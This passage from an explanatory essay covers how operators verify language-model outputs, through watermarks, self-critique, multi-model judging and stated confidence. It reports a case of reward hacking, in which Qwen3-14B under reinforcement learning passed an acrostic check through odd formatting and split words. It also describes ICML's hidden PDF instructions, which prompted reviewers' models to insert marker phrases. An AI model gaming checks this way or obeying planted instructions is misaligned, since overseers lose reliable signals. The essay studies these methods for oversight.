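On the other two marks, stronger models generally did better, with exceptions. On acrostics, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 98.5%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.8%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 55.1%, well below the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's size or reputation that it will produce a given mark, and has to test the model on that mark.

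A model can also follow the instruction so closely that its writing gets worse. Gemini 3 Pro's marks on initials were perfect, but the perplexity of its text rose from 4.33 to 67.61. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to another language model, so strange word choices raise it. A judge model gave these answers 3.94 out of 5, the lowest score in the study. The mark doesn't require this loss of quality, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached 98.3% on the same instruction with a perplexity of 7.04 and a judge's score of 4.92. On token sets, the answers stayed readable mainly because the models hardly changed them.

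The benchmark also shows why a verifier shouldn't take its threshold straight from the formula. In the researchers' training data, unmarked answers had an average z of −2.06 on initials, where the formula predicts zero. The formula takes p0 from the share of vocabulary entries that begin with each letter, but writing uses some entries far more than others. The researchers avoided this problem by testing real unmarked answers.

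### Training a model to leave a mark

Liu and colleagues then trained two of the weaker models, GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, to follow the instructions. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, but these models rarely succeeded, and stronger models couldn't supply examples of the token-set mark. So the researchers used software to make each model produce the mark, then trained the model to produce it when asked.

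The method starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees only the question. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a bonus δ to the tokens that carry the mark before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(v) ∝ exp(score(v) + δ) if token v carries the mark, and exp(score(v)) if it doesn't.

With δ = 3, the bonus raises a favoured token's probability relative to unfavoured tokens about 20-fold. For acrostics, the software adds the bonus only at the start of a sentence and only to tokens that begin with the next letter of the string. The student receives the question and the watermark instruction but no bonus. Training adjusts the student's probabilities to match the teacher's. The training data also include ordinary questions and answers without a mark.

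In a second stage, the student writes several answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those with a higher z than the group's average. On secret patterns that were new to the models, the two stages together raised average detection across the three marks from 0.100 to 0.974 for Qwen3-14B, and from 0.337 to 0.968 for GPT-OSS-20B. Judged quality stayed about the same, but perplexity rose. For Qwen3-14B on token sets, it went from 2.80 to 5.74. A model can therefore close a capability gap on one mark without becoming larger or more capable in general.

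Without the first stage, reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised detection to only 19.9% on token sets and 0.8% on initials. Detection reached 99.4% on acrostics, but the model achieved this by using odd formatting and splitting words so that the right letters landed where the verifier looked for the start of a sentence. Neither quality measure reflected the problem. Perplexity was 3.89, slightly better than before training, and the judge's score fell only from 4.82 to 4.76. The researchers noticed the problem in the formatting of the text. An operator who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model had learned to write acrostics.

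### If a missing mark raises the alarm

The benchmark measures how well a verifier can recognise marked text. If an operator instead treated a missing mark as a sign of tampering, like the company in the earlier acrostic example, the average detection rates would translate into these false-alarm rates:

| | False alarms before training | False alarms after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 2.6% |
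| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.3% | 3.2% |

The benchmark's 1% false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that pass as marked, so in this check it is the miss rate. The figures after training are averages over three marks, and the false-alarm rate depends on which mark is used. For Qwen3-14B, it would be 5.9% with token sets and 0.4% with initials.

If someone replaced the text of 1 answer in 1,000, a reviewer using a check with a 2.6% false-alarm rate would have to open about 27 alarms to find one replaced text. Before training, it would have taken about 900 alarms.

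### Hidden instructions in conference papers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) looked for reviewers who had a language model write their reviews after agreeing not to use one. The organisers drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include both phrases in its review. The phrases served as a mark, and their presence in a review suggested that a model had written it.

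They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each one, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. The conference then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

In this design the organisers control the false-alarm rate. The chance of picking a given pair of phrases is below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. A language model's weaknesses cannot raise that probability, because a model that fails to follow the instruction does not include the phrases.

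When a model doesn't follow the hidden instruction, the check misses the review it wrote. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was 80% in real reviews, and the 795 reviews caught were the successes, about 200 others escaped because the model didn't insert the phrases. The true number of misses is probably much larger, because the method was public for almost the whole review period and a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out. The organisers say the method may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone pastes a model's output straight into the review form.

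If the model is less capable, the check misses some rule-breakers but doesn't get an honest reviewer punished. That seems the right trade-off when the penalty is losing a paper. It would suit a check for dangerous conduct less well, since a miss there can do more harm than a false alarm.

### What the model's fingerprint adds

If the verifier can count the words itself, the model's count is only evidence about the model, and weak evidence while honest miscounts are common. A plain count or hash also offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who changes the text can correct the count or compute a new hash. A fingerprint that resists tampering has to depend on a secret that the tamperer doesn't know. For a language model to produce one, the operator has to put the secret in the model's prompt, where a user may be able to extract it. The operator's software could instead store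 a hash of each text as it leaves the model, which would expose any later change without the model's involvement.

A watermark is also a poor seal against tampering, because a small change to the text usually leaves the mark in place. Liu and colleagues chose marks that would survive editing, and tested them by having a model paraphrase the answers, or by replacing or deleting 30% of the words. This durability helps to establish where a text came from, but it also lets some tampering go undetected. An acrostic, for example, depends only on the first letters of sentences, so anyone can insert a forbidden passage in the middle of a sentence without disturbing it. A hash would expose that insertion but would be useless for tracing a paraphrased text.

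A watermark can add evidence of origin that the verifier couldn't have produced from the text alone. The ICML organisers had no access to the models that reviewers used, so an instruction in the PDF was one of the few ways to reach them. An outsider's mark like this depends on the competence of whichever model the writer used. A developer controls how its model picks each token and can add the bonus directly, so its mark works however poorly the model follows instructions. Neither of the two untrained models could follow the token-set instruction, but with the bonus switched on, the answers in the training data had an average z of 7.86.

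## Can a model find the faults in its own work?

A program can check a word count or an acrostic exactly. No program can tell whether an argument is sound or a diagnosis is right, so operators often ask a language model to look for faults, and the most convenient model to ask is the one that wrote the answer. This is *self-critique*, and it takes three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The same model receives the question and its answer, with an instruction to look for faults. It returns a verdict and often a description of the fault.
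3. The operator's software acts on the verdict. It accepts an answer that the model approved. If the model flagged a fault, the software asks for a revision or escalates the answer to a person.

Here the operator wants to catch wrong answers, whether or not the model broke a rule. A false alarm is a flag on a right answer, and a miss is a wrong answer that gets approved.

Early results were mixed. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and these models often stop partway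 through their reasoning to check a step. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most of these checks have little effect on the final answer.

### A better solver with the same critic

Suppose one model, the solver, writes 1,000 answers and a critic reviews them. The critic flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The table compares a solver that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 99% of the time.

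| Solver's accuracy | Wrong answers | Errors caught | Errors missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 25% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 198 | 2.9% |

The better solver leaves its users with 4 undetected errors instead of 40. But a reviewer now has to read 34 flagged answers to find one error, up from 4. The critic is as good as before, and its flags are less often correct only because there are fewer errors to find. To bring the share of correct flags back to 25%, the critic would have to wrongly flag only 1.8% of right answers, down from 20%.

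These invented rates are close to measured ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers used in training, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, 31% of flags would be right for the 90% solver and 4% for the 99% solver. The survey lists that model among checkers that are given a reference answer, which a self-critic doesn't have.

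The same arithmetic shows how revision can lower accuracy. Let r be the share of flagged wrong answers that the model corrects, and b the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. Revising every flagged answer changes the number of right answers by 60r − 180b for the weaker solver and by 6r − 198b for the better one. If the model corrects half of the flagged wrong answers, revision raises accuracy only when b is below one in six for the weaker solver and one in 66 for the better one.

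The example keeps the critic's error rates fixed, but a better solver's errors are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers and their own. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which made their mistakes easier to spot, whereas strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it.

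The judges also approved a slightly higher share of the right answers from strong models, so false flags became rarer too. If the better solver in the example reduced the catch rate to 15% and the false-flag rate to 5%, about 3% of flags would still be right, but the critic would miss 85% of the errors.

False flags are most common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that models in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. The models tended to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. When a model's own solution was wrong, it rejected a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The flags are therefore least reliable on the problems where a second opinion would be most useful to an operator.

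### The generation-verification gap

In self-critique, the same model is both solver and critic, so whatever improves the solver may also improve the critic. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. Judging is easier for some tasks, such as factoring a large number, where confirming the factors takes one multiplication but finding them can take an enormous search. It is less certain that a language model can judge a page of reasoning more easily than it can write one. The two abilities are also hard to compare directly, because random guessing gets about half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct but solves almost no competition problems.

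Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at judging solutions, and vice versa. They took three sizes of Qwen2.5 and trained two versions of each on the same maths problems. One version was rewarded for solving the problems. The other was rewarded for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were right, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. All the models then judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

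| | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems didn't change the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. The largest model's judgement improved almost as much as it did from training to verify. Getting better at solving problems can therefore improve a model's judgement, but doesn't reliably do so.

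Training to verify did improve solving, though. Across six sets of maths problems, the models trained only to verify got 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of answers right, from the smallest model to the largest. Those trained to solve got 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The 7B model trained to verify also used only about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Chen and colleagues think it had got better at recognising when a solution was going wrong, and so spent less effort on pointless checks.

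Even after this training, the 7B model got three in ten verdicts wrong. If it were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and it checked a solver that is right 99% of the time, only 2.3% of the answers it flagged as wrong would actually be wrong. The experiment also covers only small models and one subject.

A similar gap appears in safety training. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to give safe answers to prompts designed to make them break their rules. The models gave fewer harmful answers, but they got no better at judging whether an answer was harmful. One 8B model got steadily worse at it, and a 7B model stayed close to guessing. A model that rarely writes harmful answers may therefore still be poor at recognizing the ones it does write.

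Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to judge their own answers, using about 6,000 examples in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a verdict and explained it. The models' answers became safer, even against kinds of attack not in the training data. Some of the improvement may come from what Claude's explanations taught the models about safety.

### Gaps are easier to notice than false steps

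In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added invented facts to school arithmetic problems to see when models would object. One problem gave no prices. When the question included the invented fact that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the invented fact was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The problem supported neither fact, but the model could use the second to calculate an answer.

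Google's small Gemma-4-E2B called the question unanswerable in 85% of cases when it came with a useless fact and in 55% when it came with a usable one. Across four models and two versions of the test, the drop ranged from 8 to 30 percentage points. These results don't show that the models failed a check, because nobody had asked them to reject facts that came with the question, and accepting what the other person says is normal in conversation.

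Another of Madiraju's experiments is less open to that objection. He altered one intermediate value in Gemma-4-E2B's reasoning so that it contradicted the problem. The model flagged the wrong value only 34% of the time. When the altered value came late in the reasoning, the model reached the right answer in 35% of cases. When he deleted the value instead, it reached the right answer in 98%, because it detected the gap and filled it. This is a bad sign for self-critique, since a mistake in reasoning usually leaves a wrong value that later steps can use, and seldom a gap.

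Models were much worse at noticing gaps when they had to judge a finished solution. Madiraju deleted a necessary step from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. That is defensible when a reader can work out the missing step, but it makes a model's approval weak evidence that the reasoning is complete. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of unaltered solutions.

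Asking a model to do more checking can also make its answers worse. When Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before replying, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61% to 39%. It also correctly rejected only 5% of self-contradictory questions, down from 30%. He tried only one prompt on one model, so a different instruction might work better.

### The same weights make the error and judge it

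A model writes and checks its answer with the same *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. If they lead the model to a false belief, it may have a *shared blind spot*, where it relies on that belief both to write the answer and to approve it. If the error is only a careless slip, the model may well get the step right when it comes back to it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with natural ones in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models working on school arithmetic problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models still gave the right final answer, although their written reasoning never corrected the mistake. When the models' own errors led their unaltered reasoning to a wrong result, the final answer was right only 7% to 11% of the time.

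A shared blind spot would produce this result, but a difference in problem difficulty could too. Phan and colleagues planted their mistakes in problems that the models could usually solve, whereas natural errors occur mostly on problems that a model finds hard. The models may have recovered from the planted mistakes more often because those problems were easier. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give a model its own errors and another model's errors on problems of equal difficulty.

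The recoveries also show that a model can detect more faults than it reports. The R1 models wrote out a correction in fewer than 6% of cases, so an operator reading their reasoning would have found almost no sign that they had noticed a fault. Phan and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the silent recoveries. When they strengthened this pattern, the models became better at spotting mistakes.

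Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked five small models whether the answer they had just chosen was correct, and used the probability of "True" as a score. On school science questions, Qwen2.5 7B gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 89% of the time. Using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the score, which requires no second question, reduced this to 56%. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the figure for the same model's self-check was only 67%. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, it was 36%, meaning that it usually scored wrong answers above right ones.

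We would expect a model to repeat a misconception when it checks itself, so these results fit the idea of a shared blind spot. But Phalod warns that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. The wording of the check mattered too, as Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 55% on the misconceptions with one prompt and 62% with another that presented the task as an audit.

### Do models favour their own work?

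A critic might also be lenient because the work is its own. Researchers call this *self-preference* and disagree about how common it is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

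*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested how 20 models judged their own answers against another model's answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own, nine favoured the other model's, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over text by other models.

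Part of the disagreement is over what counts as bias. A strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research in which this explained most of strong judges' self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. Models also tend to give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and they usually find their own text predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared each judge's own outputs with others it found equally predictable. Among the most predictable texts, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means none) was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

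Self-preference would do the most harm on work that has no answer key, because operators have more reason to rely on self-critique there than in mathematics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Models' work of this kind therefore still has faults, and a model that overrates its own output would miss some of them.

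### How much a second opinion adds

An operator can try to avoid a model's blind spots by asking other models and taking a vote. The vote helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0, all k votes count in full, and with ρ = 1 they amount to a single vote.

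In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Adding judges with the same correlation would help little, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

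Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people disagreed on some of the questions. But he found that shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

His judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are more accurate, but their errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as closely correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company, but the correlation between the errors of frontier models and small open models was only 0.07.

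Suppose the operator in the earlier example adds a second critic that also catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers, and raises an alarm only if both critics flag an answer. If each critic errs with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err on the same answer is e² + ρe(1 − e). The table applies this formula with the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, assuming that the same correlations hold for right and wrong answers.

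| Correlation between the critics' errors | Errors that both catch | Flags that are right, 90% solver | Flags that are right, 99% solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the second critic repeats the first) | 60% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 0.56 (two frontier models) | 49% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 0.07 (a frontier and a small open model) | 38% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 0 (independent) | 36% | 50% | 8.3% |

Adding a second frontier model makes the flags barely more credible. A more independent critic makes them much more credible, but the pair then catches fewer errors because the two models also agree less often about wrong answers. In practice, a small model would also be a worse critic than assumed in the table. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time,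 slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety questions, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

Another common suggestion is to have the same model check its answer in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the answer but not the reasoning behind it. This should help with errors caused by following earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their conversation history already contained some. But a fresh context can't remove a false belief that is in the weights. The models in Phalod's study were given only the question and the answer to judge, and some still rated their misconceptions highly. Even separate training doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, and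 their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Tools can make a bigger difference, because a calculator or a test program doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The study behind the 33.6% and 16.2% error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey also tested a simple program that compared each final answer to the same maths problems with the reference answer. It passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, mostly because they were in an unexpected format. With the 99% accurate solver, it would catch all ten errors, and 9% of the answers it flagged would be wrong. But the program needs the reference answer, and an operator who had that would have little need for a critique. Without a reference answer, a tool can check only parts of the work, such as the arithmetic or whether the code runs, and the model still has to judge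 the rest.

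## Does a model know how likely it is to be right?

When nobody has a reference answer, an operator can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This costs one extra line of output, and the operator can use the figure as a gate:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence, say 85%.
2. The operator's software compares that figure with a threshold, say 90%.
3. If the figure reaches the threshold, the software releases the answer. Otherwise it withholds the answer or sends it to a person.

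The same gate can control an agent's actions, such as sending an email or changing a database. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that handles quotes for business customers. The assistant uses thresholds chosen for a target error rate, and a person is the final stage. It takes its confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, because the confidence models state in words tends to be too high.

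A false alarm here is a right answer that the gate holds back, and a miss is a wrong answer that it releases.

### Three models and one gate

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right, and the operator sets the gate at 90% confidence. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 95%. Model B gives every answer 80%. Model C gives 95% to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 20% to the other 200, of which 40 are right.

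| | Answers escalated | False alarms | Misses | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1825 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Model C | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.07 |

A model has perfect *calibration* if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence c, the share that are right is also c. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the size of the group:

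ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Model A has one group, with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its calibration error is 0.15. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the operator choose which answers to check.

Model B lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher figures than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the same AUC used for the watermark tests, applied here to right and wrong answers. Model C's answers form 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher figure in 121,600 pairs and ties in 36,800. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.875. A model that always states the same figure scores 0.5, the same as chance.

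The *Brier score* combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)².

A lower score is better. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures poor calibration and is zero only when c = p, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. A measure with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The second term is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so a model scores better if it separates answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. Model A's score is 0.0225 + 0.16, while model C's score of 0.07 comes entirely from the second term.

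An operator still has to look at what the gate does. Models A and B have similar Brier scores, but with one the gate lets every error through, and with the other a person has to check everything.

### From early results to frontier models

The first results were encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The probabilities that the largest models assigned to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right, and calibration improved with size. The models also answered open questions, and the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave to "True", the self-check that Phalod later used. This score separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know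 an answer, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

Those scores were probabilities taken from the model's output. Training with human feedback later distorted them, and companies often stopped disclosing them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore asked models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 to state how likely their answers were to be right. The stated figures were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers, often with half the calibration error.

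Asking for several answers, each with its own probability, improved calibration further but didn't always help with ranking. On questions about popular misconceptions, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one cut its calibration error from 0.389 to 0.203. But a measure of its accuracy when only its most confident answers were kept got worse, falling from 0.545 to 0.455.

By July 2026 the best models could match a person on ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence. In it, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The last column of this table adds the score each model would have got by always stating its own overall accuracy,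 as model B does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a very slightly lower Brier score before rounding. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The gap between them is clearer in the last column, where Claude's figures improved on a constant answer by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. GPT-5 had the lowest calibration error of the models, at 0.067, compared with 0.086 for Gemini.

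Five of the 15 models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% each time. This comparison makes some of them look worse than they are. A model that is right 67.3% of the time and always states 67.3% scores 0.220, because that figure is not close to either possible outcome, 0% (wrong) or 100% (right). Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy. Nearly all the probabilities it stated were either about 25% or at least 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

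Good results on such questions don't carry over to the hardest problems. A confidence threshold of 50% would have let through all 100 of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's attempts at geometry conjectures, though about 90 of them failed.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues reported high AUROCs of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash on trivia questions. They kept only 99 questions, on which the models made eight and nine errors respectively, so these estimates are rough.

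Asking again for confidence in the same answers, with different wording, moved 4% to 9% of them across a threshold of 80%. If an operator used that threshold to send each answer to a user or a reviewer, the change in wording alone would redirect 40 to 90 of every 1,000 answers.

Mistakes in an answer key can make a model look overconfident. When Meyer and colleagues checked the errors by hand, they found seven right answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. Any that the model had given confidently would have counted as confident errors.

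### Small models are almost always certain

Smaller models often behave like model A. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of their answers. Two never stated a confidence below 50%. A gate at 90% would release nearly all of these models' answers.

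Cacioli used one short prompt, and a more detailed one might produce more varied figures. He also tried offering ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but that prompt disrupted the answers themselves, and five of the models got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found a similar pattern in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, both on school science questions and on questions about popular misconceptions. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to the confidence that models of every size stated. They were still poor at identifying their errors. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence distinguished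 right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.509).

An operator who looks only at calibration could therefore mistake a more accurate model for one that reports lower confidence on its wrong answers. If model A were 95% accurate, its constant confidence figure would be perfectly calibrated, but the gate would still catch none of its errors.

Training models to reason doesn't stop them being overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled maths answers from three small reasoning models in September 2026. The models stated confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers, and they often stated high confidence on wrong answers too.

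### What the model holds internally

A model can have information about its chances of being right even when the confidence it states is uninformative. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they got it right, then fitted a linear readout to predict this accuracy from the model's internal activity. For one Qwen model, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second readout predicted the confidence the model would state.

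Each readout corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the information that predicts whether the model will be right is nearly separate from the information that determines the confidence it states.

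The similarity between the two directions also depended on the prompt. On a related measure, it was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same prompt. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model treats signs of effort as engagement with the problem when they indicate difficulty.

Asking for confidence in a separate request may therefore help, but in Meyer and colleagues' results the effect depended on the model. A second request for the probability that the answer was true raised the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5 but lowered it from 0.956 to 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash.

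*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the confidence figure a model states. The researchers altered and blocked parts of a model's internal activity and found that it assesses its answer while writing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked how confident it is. The stored assessment contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Both accounts could be true, since a model can assess its answer in some detail and still assess it badly. Model size may also matter, as Cacioli notes that this work used Gemma 3 27B, which stated a wider range of figures than the smaller models he tested.

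### Confidence during reasoning

Some agents state their confidence after each step of a solution, so that software can make them go back when their confidence drops. This works only if confidence falls when the model makes a mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, October 2026) tested whether it does, using maths problems and four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the models stated how confident they were in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. In a test on 100 solutions with known errors, it had found the exact step in 85.

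When the models made their first mistake, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by at least 10 points on 8.7% of Llama's errors and on at most 1.6% of the other models'. Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so Theron compared right and wrong steps at the same position. The AUROC for telling them apart by confidence was between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

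The models' confidence in the whole solution also stayed close to their confidence in the latest step. It should have fallen as small doubts about each step accumulated, as they do in the strict word-count check.

The models did respond to doubt that came from outside. Theron cut off solutions just after the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with either 10% or 95%, and let the models continue. Inserting 10% raised their success rate by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points. But inserting 10% after a correct step also made them abandon sound reasoning. When Llama was instructed to re-examine earlier steps if confidence was low, its success rate on those solutions fell by 22.8 points.

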